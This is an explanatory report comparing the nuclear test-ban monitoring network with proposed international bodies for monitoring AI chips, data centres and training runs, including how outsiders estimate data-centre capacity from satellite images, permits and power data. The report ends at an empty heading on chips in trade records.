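# A Shared International AI Monitoring System Modelled on the Nuclear Test-Ban Network

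## What is the test-ban monitoring system, and what would an AI version share?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. Its monitoring organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect such explosions. It gives every member state the same data, and each state decides for itself whether someone has tested a bomb.

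Some arms control researchers think this arrangement could be a model for monitoring artificial intelligence. A shared AI monitoring system would be infrastructure that collects data on AI activity and gives it to all member states. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. The test-ban network is one of their examples. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing power, with on-site inspections as a backup.

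### The network

The treaty's sensors make up the International Monitoring System (IMS). Most detect waves in rock, water or air, and the rest sample the air for radioactivity. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of construction at the end of 2025. A facility is certified if it meets the organisation's technical specifications.

| Type of facility | What it measures | Planned | Certified |
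|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | Waves in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Pressure waves in the air, too low to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles in the air and, at some stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
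| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The total of 307 is 91 per cent of the plan. It was unchanged in July 2026, when Tonga ratified the treaty and CTBTO (2026) counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications.

### One explosion, step by step

At 03:30 Universal Time on 3 September 2017, the ground shook near North Korea's nuclear test site. Seismic waves reached one station after another, and the stations sent their recordings to the International Data Centre (IDC), the part of the CTBTO that receives, processes and distributes IMS data. Software there searches each recording for signals, then works out which signals from different stations came from the same source. Seismologists know how fast the waves travel, so they can use the differences in arrival time to calculate where and when the shaking began.

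The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that thirty-six seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, which put the magnitude at 5.8. Member states had the raw data immediately, a first automatic analysis after about an hour, and more refined versions within four and six hours. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that such staged releases are routine. The first list draws on primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, the second adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound data, and the third adds any data that has arrived since.

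Human analysts at the IDC then reviewed the automatic results and issued their reviewed bulletin on 5 September, using data from 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. They raised the magnitude to 6.1 and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres, within the 1,000 that an on-site inspection may cover under the treaty. They found the event consistent with a man-made explosion. A much smaller event eight and a half minutes later was not an explosion, and later evidence pointed to the collapse of the underground cavity.

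None of this established that the explosion was nuclear. Seismic and acoustic waves don't show whether a blast was nuclear or chemical, so the CTBTO treats an explosion as nuclear only once a station has found radioactive material from it, usually xenon gas. The xenon has to leak out of the ground and drift to a station, which can take weeks. By April 2018 the network had detected no radioactivity from the test, and the CTBTO thought there was very little chance of detecting any later.

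So the largest explosion the network has recorded in North Korea never met the network's own standard of proof. This hardly mattered in practice, because the *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea's September 2017 Nuclear Test* records that North Korea declared a hydrogen bomb test within hours, and a chemical explosion of that size would have needed something like a hundred thousand tonnes of explosive. But the CTBTO kept to its role. In a statement that day, its head, Lassina Zerbo, spoke of an "unusual seismic event" (CTBTO, 2017), although his staff had already located it at the test site.

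The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. In 2006, when only 60 per cent of the network was running, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the first and smallest test, and a station 7,500 kilometres away at Yellowknife, Canada, picked up xenon two weeks later. More than 60 stations recorded the 2009 test. In 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the test, and member states had data before North Korea announced it. Stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon some weeks afterwards. This is a good record, but North Korea announced all six tests and everybody was watching the site, so it provides little evidence of how well the network would detect small explosions that a state wants to hide.

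In February 2026, the United States accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), reports that CTBTO head Robert Floyd first replied that the network had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. Eleven days later, Floyd said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that, so their cause could not be determined with confidence from the data alone.

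A US official, Christopher Yeaw, put the seismic event's magnitude at about 2.75 and called it a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation. The recording came from a single IMS station in Kazakhstan, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies as PS23. The two governments have access to the same seismic record but disagree about what it shows, and the CTBTO has endorsed neither view.

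### A treaty that is not in force

The treaty allows short-notice on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it takes effect. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that there can be no inspections until then, and that the network may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

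Although the treaty is not in force, a preparatory commission that uses the CTBTO's name has been building and operating the sensors since the late 1990s, drawing on two decades of joint trials by a group of scientists. The legal basis for this work is thin. The treaty requires the monitoring to be ready on the day it enters into force, and the signatories took this as authority to start. Giovannini (2021), in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*, stresses that states send their raw data voluntarily while the arrangement is provisional. They also fund the arrangement, which had a 2025 budget of $139 million, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

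### Six features

For anyone who wants to copy the system, six parts stand out as making it work. Most of them are written into the treaty and its protocol (CTBTO, 2023).

1. Independent physical sensors. The instruments respond to waves and particles, and they need no declaration from the state that caused them. Independence here does not mean that Vienna owns the equipment. Host states own and operate every station. The protection lies in the physics and in the number of stations: a large explosion shows up in dozens of countries at once, and no single host can suppress it.

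2. Continuous collection. Primary seismic stations must send uninterrupted data. They fall somewhat short of this, with average availability of about 88 per cent in 2024, but nobody has to suspect anything before the recording starts.

3. Common calibration. Station operators and the CTBTO calibrate the seismic and infrasound instruments every year, and the radionuclide laboratories take annual proficiency tests. A reading from one country therefore means the same as a reading from another.

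4. Equal access to raw and processed data. Every member state may have everything: the original recordings, the event lists and the analysts' bulletins. Many states lack the staff to use them, so the CTBTO also supplies software and training for national data centres.

5. No verdict by the secretariat. The protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. The secretariat is not wholly silent, however. The IDC screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and it scores each event against agreed criteria. A state that reads only the screened bulletin is already leaning on Vienna's analysis. (Whether withholding a verdict is wise is a separate argument.)

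6. Hosting spread over many states. The full network will stand in 89 countries. Most members thus contribute nothing but money, while a large minority have a station of their own to look after, and some struggle with it. Host countries must pay to run their auxiliary seismic stations, and several developing countries have needed outside help to keep theirs working.

### What an AI system would have to measure

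AI models run on specialised chips. Companies install these by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast connections between the machines. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves it, and a big one uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the computation done whenever someone uses the finished model. Compute is the computing power used for either.

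The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A training run on 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second and reaching 40 per cent of that speed, uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A cluster ten times as large would get there in ten days. An observer who knows the number and type of chips in a building still needs to know how long the run lasted and what share of their rated speed the chips reached, and both depend on what the operator did. If half the chips were used to answer customers' questions during those 100 days, the training run was half as big, but the building may have looked much the same.

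Several proposals nevertheless use FLOP as their measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the scale of training with FLOP thresholds, and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them.

A shared system could carry three kinds of data. The first is data on compute: how many AI chips exist, where they are, who owns them and how much power they draw. The test-ban network (the IMS) records explosions but keeps no comparable inventory of warheads or uranium.

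Data on training runs most closely resemble what the IMS records, since a run has a place, a beginning, an end and a size. A report might give the date a company started a run above an agreed number of FLOP. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) bases its analysis on an agreement of this kind that would require the United States and China to declare every run above a threshold in advance.

The remaining kind is data on AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A monitoring system might also collect near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Incidents have no unit like the FLOP and no instrument detects them, so someone has to notice that something went wrong, work out that an AI system contributed, and report it.

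### An explosion sends its own signal

A nuclear explosion sends energy through rock, water and air whether or not the tester cooperates. The central difficulty for an AI version is that a training run sends out nothing comparable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the related point that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a smuggled chip gives off nothing that a passive detector would catch.

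The contrast between nuclear tests and AI training runs is easy to overstate. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. In 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections. Daley recounts that the United States wanted seven a year under a comprehensive ban and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests out. And Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", because it takes chips, power and coordination on a scale that is hard to hide.

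An outsider can see that a data centre is running, but not what it is being used for. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The test-ban network has a milder version of this problem when it records an explosion that may or may not be nuclear. Detecting radioactive xenon can settle that question, but AI has no equivalent test that experts accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI lacks a similar method for spotting a harmful outcome before it occurs, and attempts to interpret a model's inner workings have not yet produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

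Even a perfect measurement of AI training would need constant reinterpretation. A 500-tonne explosion means the same today as it did in 1996, but a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model as methods improve. Some models now also gain abilities through extra inference, without a new training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a timescale of 6 to 24 months, and expect that inspection rules would need continuous revision.

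The most serious consequence is that the operator would hold the evidence. The seismometer in Kazakhstan recorded the events of June 2020 without any help from China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two examples of how an AI agreement might be checked. Inspectors could count chips on site, or they could rerun a declared workload to see whether it happened as stated. Both require the operator to give inspectors access. Daley's list of what a monitor might ask for goes further and includes how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used, the network traffic and the training workload itself. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service would also like to have every item on that list.

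## What shared AI monitoring bodies have been proposed?

The operator of a data centre holds most of the evidence about a training run, so anyone designing a shared AI monitoring system has to decide who must hand over data and who can see it. Several groups have published designs, and none fully copies the test-ban pattern. Most would gather the data in one place and pass on only part of it or only the conclusions. A proposed chip register called OHGOOD would open its records to all states and the public, but those records would show who controls the chips and not what is trained on them.

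The designs differ in what data the body collects, who supplies it, who may see it, who interprets it, and what happens when something looks wrong. Several leave one or two of these questions open, often who may see the data, which is an odd omission in proposals for international transparency.

### A network with inspectors behind it

The proposal that borrows most openly from the CTBTO came from Uppsala University in June 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would collect data on electricity use from power grids, chip export records, patterns in how customers' software calls cloud services, and telemetry that operators volunteer, such as their hardware's power draw and temperature. A new treaty organisation would send inspectors when the data show an anomaly or a member state asks, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. Some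 anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

The case for an international inspectorate rests on the Uppsala database, which covers treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted the inspectors into three types: the states themselves, a new organisation created by the treaty, and an existing organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from a new or existing organisation in 47.4 per cent of cases. Bilateral treaties did so in 4.9 per cent and otherwise left the two sides to inspect each other. The explanation offered is that two governments can organise mutual inspections but a hundred would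 struggle to, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politics.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of the 99 mechanisms in the database counts once, 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones used institutional inspectors, so more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not. The database also records what states were willing to sign rather than what worked.

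An inspectorate whose findings have authority departs from the test-ban model, in which the secretariat leaves the verdict to states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take only the monitoring network from the CTBTO. They model the institution on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose international civil servants enforce the chemical weapons ban. They want members to share information but do not specify whether every member would receive the raw data.

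The network would also be less independent than a seismometer. Grid operators, cloud companies and data centres all work inside the country they would report on, and its government could pressure them. Export records are more independent, because a chip that crosses a border legally leaves one record with the exporter and another with the importer. But they would miss chips that a country makes for itself, as China has begun to do.

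The Uppsala proposal acknowledges three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. First, AI chips have many civilian uses, unlike sarin, and inspectors would have to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. Second, recruiting inspectors would be difficult. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear facilities, earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which makes recruitment harder. Third, AI changes too fast for inspection rules to last, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold.

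A body that only passed data on would be less affected by the problems of dual use and pay, because it would not have to judge capabilities and could manage with fewer AI experts. But the member states would then have to find those experts themselves, and few governments could.

### Registers of chips

Other proposals start with a simpler step, listing who has AI chips, an idea that is a few years old. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* summarises a report that suggested an international registry of AI chips and reports on the compute developers use for training. The report's reasons were that large-scale compute can be detected and measured, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies make it.

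The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes a Global Compute Registry in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a paper it wrote for Italy's G7 presidency. Anyone who owns a large computing cluster in a member state would report its location, its capacity and any change of ownership. Owners would also have to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and report whom they allow to use the cluster and for what purpose. A consortium of member states would run the registry. The G7 would help to found the consortium, but any country could join, and the think tank regards China's participation as essential.

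The consortium would use the entries to write standards for the responsible use of compute and set the thresholds above which a training run counts as high-risk. It would also publish an annual report on how much compute exists worldwide and how fast the total is likely to grow. The Centre for Future Generations does not specify who may read the individual entries or what should happen if one of them is false.

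At the other extreme, OHGOOD (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database) would be an international non-profit that tracks each chip through its life. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip. The manufacturer would register each chip under a unique identifier. When a chip is sold, the buyer would have to confirm the sale, so that a company couldn't remove chips from its record by naming a buyer who never received them. Cloud companies would record who rents their chips, and owners would report chips they destroy or lose. The register would drop people who buy a few chips for gaming but keep a note of the sale in case the chips turn up elsewhere.

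There are four options for access to the chip register. Each state could see only the chips on its own territory, all the states in a treaty could see everything, vetted organisations could apply to use the data, or the register could be public. The designers prefer a public register as a starting point. The IAEA provides a precedent, since it publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors. A public register would let anybody interpret the data, whereas the test-ban treaty guarantees access only to member states.

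OHGOOD could use deposits to keep the register's entries accurate. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price, and whoever owns the chip would get the money back in five yearly instalments. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year. If nobody claimed an instalment, the authorities would know that the chip's entry was probably out of date, and they could start with its last known owner. Owners would lose part of the deposit if random checks showed that they had registered a batch wrongly. The scheme is attractive because it needs the agreement of only one stage of the supply chain, whereas a treaty needs that of many governments. It should work well against carelessness, but it probably wouldn't deter a government that wanted to hide 10,000 such chips, which would lose $20 million in deposits on hardware worth $400 million.

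*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop dangerously large training runs everywhere. One component is a Global Compute Supply Registry, to which chipmakers and their factories would report how many AI chips they produce, the chips' specifications and who buys them. Auditors would check these reports, sometimes without warning, against factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. A separate database would trace each chip after its sale.

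An international body would keep the registry and alert national regulators to signs of trouble, but it could not block sales. Governments would do that by refusing export licences, and they could also investigate customers or fine companies that misreport. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a working group should define which chips count, with members drawn from US and European agencies and the main chip-producing countries in an alliance of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The proposed group does not include China, although a global registry would be of little use without China's factories.

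A chip register that relies on owners to file the first report fails when an owner doesn't report. If the manufacturer files it instead, the chip is on record before it reaches a customer, and somebody can notice if later reports are missing. There are also far fewer manufacturers than owners. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and the other five are American, so such a registry would contain little information about chips that Chinese companies make in China.

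### Reports on how companies use the chips

To learn how companies use their chips, a monitoring body needs reports from the developers who train models or the compute providers that rent out chips.

In May 2024 Robert Trager, a programme director at Oxford University, called for both groups to report internationally. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) gives his reasoning. A developer can avoid scrutiny by splitting a training run among several providers in different countries. Suppose regulators examine any run above 10^26 FLOP. If a developer divides a run just over that threshold equally among three cloud companies, each handles about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and no regulator examines it. Only someone who has all three reports, and knows they concern the same customer, can add them up.

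Trager's purpose requires combining the reports, but not sending them to every state. A central office could add them up and alert the countries concerned. The account of his talk doesn't specify who would receive the reports or what the response would be. It does cover the objections. Cloud customers want confidentiality, so providers should report only metadata where possible (data about a computing job, such as its size, without its contents). *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper that Trager co-wrote, argues that providers can tell whether a customer is training a large model or running inference, and how much compute the job takes, from non-confidential information that they mostly have already.

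Trager accepts that governments' national security concerns may call for exceptions, which could exempt much of what the regime is meant to cover. A seismometer records a military explosion as readily as any other, but these exceptions might exclude the training runs that rival governments most want to know about.

Belfield proposes a larger institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would write safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor whether developers follow them, and spread the benefits of the technology. At first the agency would compare what companies have published with the rules and with the findings of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. It might then check data centres remotely, using cryptographic methods that reveal nothing about the content of a computation. On-site audits would come last. Belfield expects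 this to be slow, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its own model for inspections.

Belfield contrasts his agency with an International AI Organisation that Trager and others proposed in 2023. Trager's organisation would certify countries, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and clusters. A body that certifies countries needs to know how well each national regulator does its job, so the details of a training run can stay within the country. Belfield's agency would hold those details itself.

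Belfield expects the safety institutes to share information with each other, such as when a company plans to begin training. He also expects them to share test results with partners in confidence, and probably to publish them with some details removed. But the agency would decide whether a country complies. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling chips would not protect a country for long, because AI chips go out of date within a few years.

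Belfield thinks China would probably not join, because of the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to US controls on chip exports, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. He therefore considers an agency of US allies more likely. Its members could share everything with each other but would learn nothing directly about AI development in China, even though the US-China rivalry is what makes monitoring attractive.

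Other designs also rely on audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause their development. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors could check.

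### Monitoring a ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has made the most drastic proposal, which also has the most detailed design. It wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

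Each member would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would file a register of these clusters within 120 days, giving each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

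Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would first submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the run could begin only with approval. Smaller runs would face no oversight. A cluster of sixteen H100s, just small enough to stay off the register, could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. This assumes that each chip runs at half its peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

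Checking the register would be much harder than writing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips is relatively easy to find. It treats detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and expects serious difficulty below 100. A limit of 16 chips is far too low for anyone to police from outside, and MIRI is relying on sales records, police work and informants to find the clusters that outside monitoring would miss.

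Under the draft treaty, members would accept continuous verification inside declared data centres, by inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use or other means. The technical body would also have an information consolidation division. As described in If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of an earlier version of the treaty, the division would receive whistleblowers' reports and what governments discover by national technical means, such as their own satellites and intercepted signals. In the test-ban system, data flows the other way, from the centre to states, each of which may privately combine it with its own intelligence.

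Whether members get data back depends on the version. In MIRI's 2025 paper, the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would also have to be present at the data centre and approve each monitored run in writing. The article on training gives the other members no comparable right. In this respect the arrangement resembles a bilateral exchange, like the US-China agreement in Daley's analysis, but with worldwide membership.

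The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under this draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it decided that a run violated the treaty. It would then have to give all members enough information to determine for themselves whether a violation had occurred. If the agency cleared a run that another country still distrusted, that country would have to lodge a complaint and ask the agency's Executive Council for any relevant information the council had.

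The two versions also differ on who decides. In the 2025 paper, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. In the earlier version, the council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and mostly decides by majority.

The response to an anomaly could be severe. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack or destroy the chips by military force. A single state could do either by itself if it had credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards.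 An individual government would then make the final judgement, much as it does under the test-ban treaty, but it might have to decide whether to bomb a data centre without routine access to the data on declared runs.

### Which designs distribute the data?

Only OHGOOD would give every state the full records by default. The Uppsala network might do so, but its designers have not settled the terms, and Trager's reporting regime is not described in enough detail to classify. The other designs collect data from many countries centrally, then either release totals, warnings or verdicts, or share the details within a smaller group.

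One reason for this pattern is that most of the centralised bodies exist to enforce something, whether a ban, a safety standard or limits on chip exports, and an enforcer needs a finding to act on. The CTBTO has no power to punish anybody, so it can share its data without issuing a finding. Another reason is secrecy, since training code consists largely of trade secrets, unlike recordings of ground motion, which contain none.

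Centralising puts smaller members at a disadvantage. Under the test-ban system, a country with a handful of seismologists can examine the same recordings as the United States and dispute its conclusions, whereas most of the AI designs would require that country to rely on someone else's findings.

| Design | What it collects | From whom | Who may see it | Who interprets it | What follows an anomaly |
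|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Monitoring Network | Power-grid, chip-export and cloud data; voluntary telemetry | Not listed; presumably grid operators, customs authorities, cloud companies and data centres | Members would share information, on terms still open | A new treaty organisation | On-site inspection, in some cases automatic |
| Global Compute Registry | Location, capacity and users of large clusters | Owners of clusters | Annual totals for the public; access to entries still open | A consortium of member states | Not specified |
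| OHGOOD | Ownership, rental and destruction of chips | Manufacturers, buyers, cloud companies | Everyone, by default | Anyone; national regulators investigate | Investigation, lost deposits, fines, loss of chip supplies |
| Global Compute Supply Registry | Chip production, specifications and sales | Chipmakers and their factories | The international body; national regulators receive warnings | The international body and national regulators | Refused export licences, fines, sanctions |
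| Reporting regime for developers and compute providers | Metadata on computing jobs | Developers and compute providers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| International AI Agency | Company documents, test results, remote checks, audits | Companies and national safety institutes | The agency and partner institutes; some results public | The agency | No large exports of advanced chips to non-compliant states |
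| Coalition Technical Body (MIRI, 2025 paper) | Register of clusters; code, data and size of training runs | Member states | The United States and China, for declared runs | The technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | A halt to the run, sanctions, disruption of the project |
| International Superintelligence Agency (earlier version) | Register of clusters; details of training runs; states' intelligence; whistleblower reports | Member states and individuals | The agency; all members once it finds a violation | The agency and its fifteen-seat council | Inspection, sanctions, force as a last resort |

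## What can be seen of AI development from outside?

Anyone with commercial satellite images and public records can find a large data centre and estimate its size without the operator's permission, though they cannot see what its chips are computing. People who doubt that AI could be monitored often argue that software, unlike a bomb, has no physical signature, but this is only half right for the largest projects.

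### Buildings and cooling plant

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a large data centre has to release outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the working manual of a research group that maps these sites, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The search usually starts with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

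The cooling plant also gives a rough measure of size:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The researchers counted seven cooling towers on one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. To estimate the number of chips, the researchers divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They often have to infer the type of chip from the owner and the date the site opened.

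Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures available for comparison, but the researchers had tuned the model on the same data, so this test overstates its accuracy. Misidentifying equipment can cause bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design is even harder to assess, because it has no obvious external fans and can house tens of thousands of chips.

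Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates for November. The largest operating site on its list is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which led the list in September, is second, with 946 megawatts. The margin of error could easily reverse their order. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

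Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the error in an estimate. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cooling plant at Colossus 2 could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. A company filing indicated at least 830.

Finding all the sites is harder than measuring one. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, the best public map of AI data centres, covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, concentrates on those that will reach about 100 megawatts, and consists mostly of American ones. A government with its own satellites could probably do better.

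Coverage is worst for China, where a monitoring body would most need it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned expansion because it had too little information. Outsiders can still estimate the capacity of individual Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the previous estimates as 184 megawatts and 89,000 chips.

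Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Outside observers can therefore catch a company exaggerating its progress, and they can often see a new site many months before it opens. This gives satellites an advantage over the test-ban network, which can record an explosion only after it has happened.

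After construction ends, the outside of the building changes little. Cars in the car park suggest that staff are there, but show little else. The Federation of American Scientists suggests research into thermal images, which might show heat from the walls, chillers and substations. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take such images at 3.5-metre resolution. They could help show whether a site is operating, but not what its computers are doing.

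### Permits, procurement and electricity

Permit documents can contain details about a data centre that photographs don't show. American data centres normally need air-quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel, and the applications may include the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and even blueprints. Epoch AI uses these documents to estimate, before the buildings exist, how large a site will become. The estimates can be wrong because companies change their plans, and some install much less backup power than the site's peak demand. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't publish such documents.

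Permits are most useful to outside observers when they can be checked against photographs. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, and xAI began to dismantle the extra ones after residents complained. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in an image from October, by which time xAI had permission for 15 permanent ones. An international monitor would also compare declared limits with independent counts, but on a larger scale. The comparison worked in Memphis because the turbines stood outdoors, where they could be photographed from above.

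Procurement records identify buyers that are too small for satellites to pick out. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The records revealed purchases only where contracts named the chips, and C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement.

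Unlike pictures of fans, electricity data can measure how much power a site uses rather than how much it could use. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that a government could convert the energy reaching a data centre into a rough estimate of the FLOP it performs. They warn that these coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They also expect a government would have to get the data by espionage or by measuring the grid with its own devices, since foreign utilities have no duty to share their readings.

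Some utilities publish useful figures on the power they supply to AI companies. The Memphis utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. But grid data miss any electricity that a site generates for itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that xAI powered the Colossus 2 site quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. An analyst who relied on Memphis grid data alone would have underestimated the site's power supply.

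### Chips in the trade records

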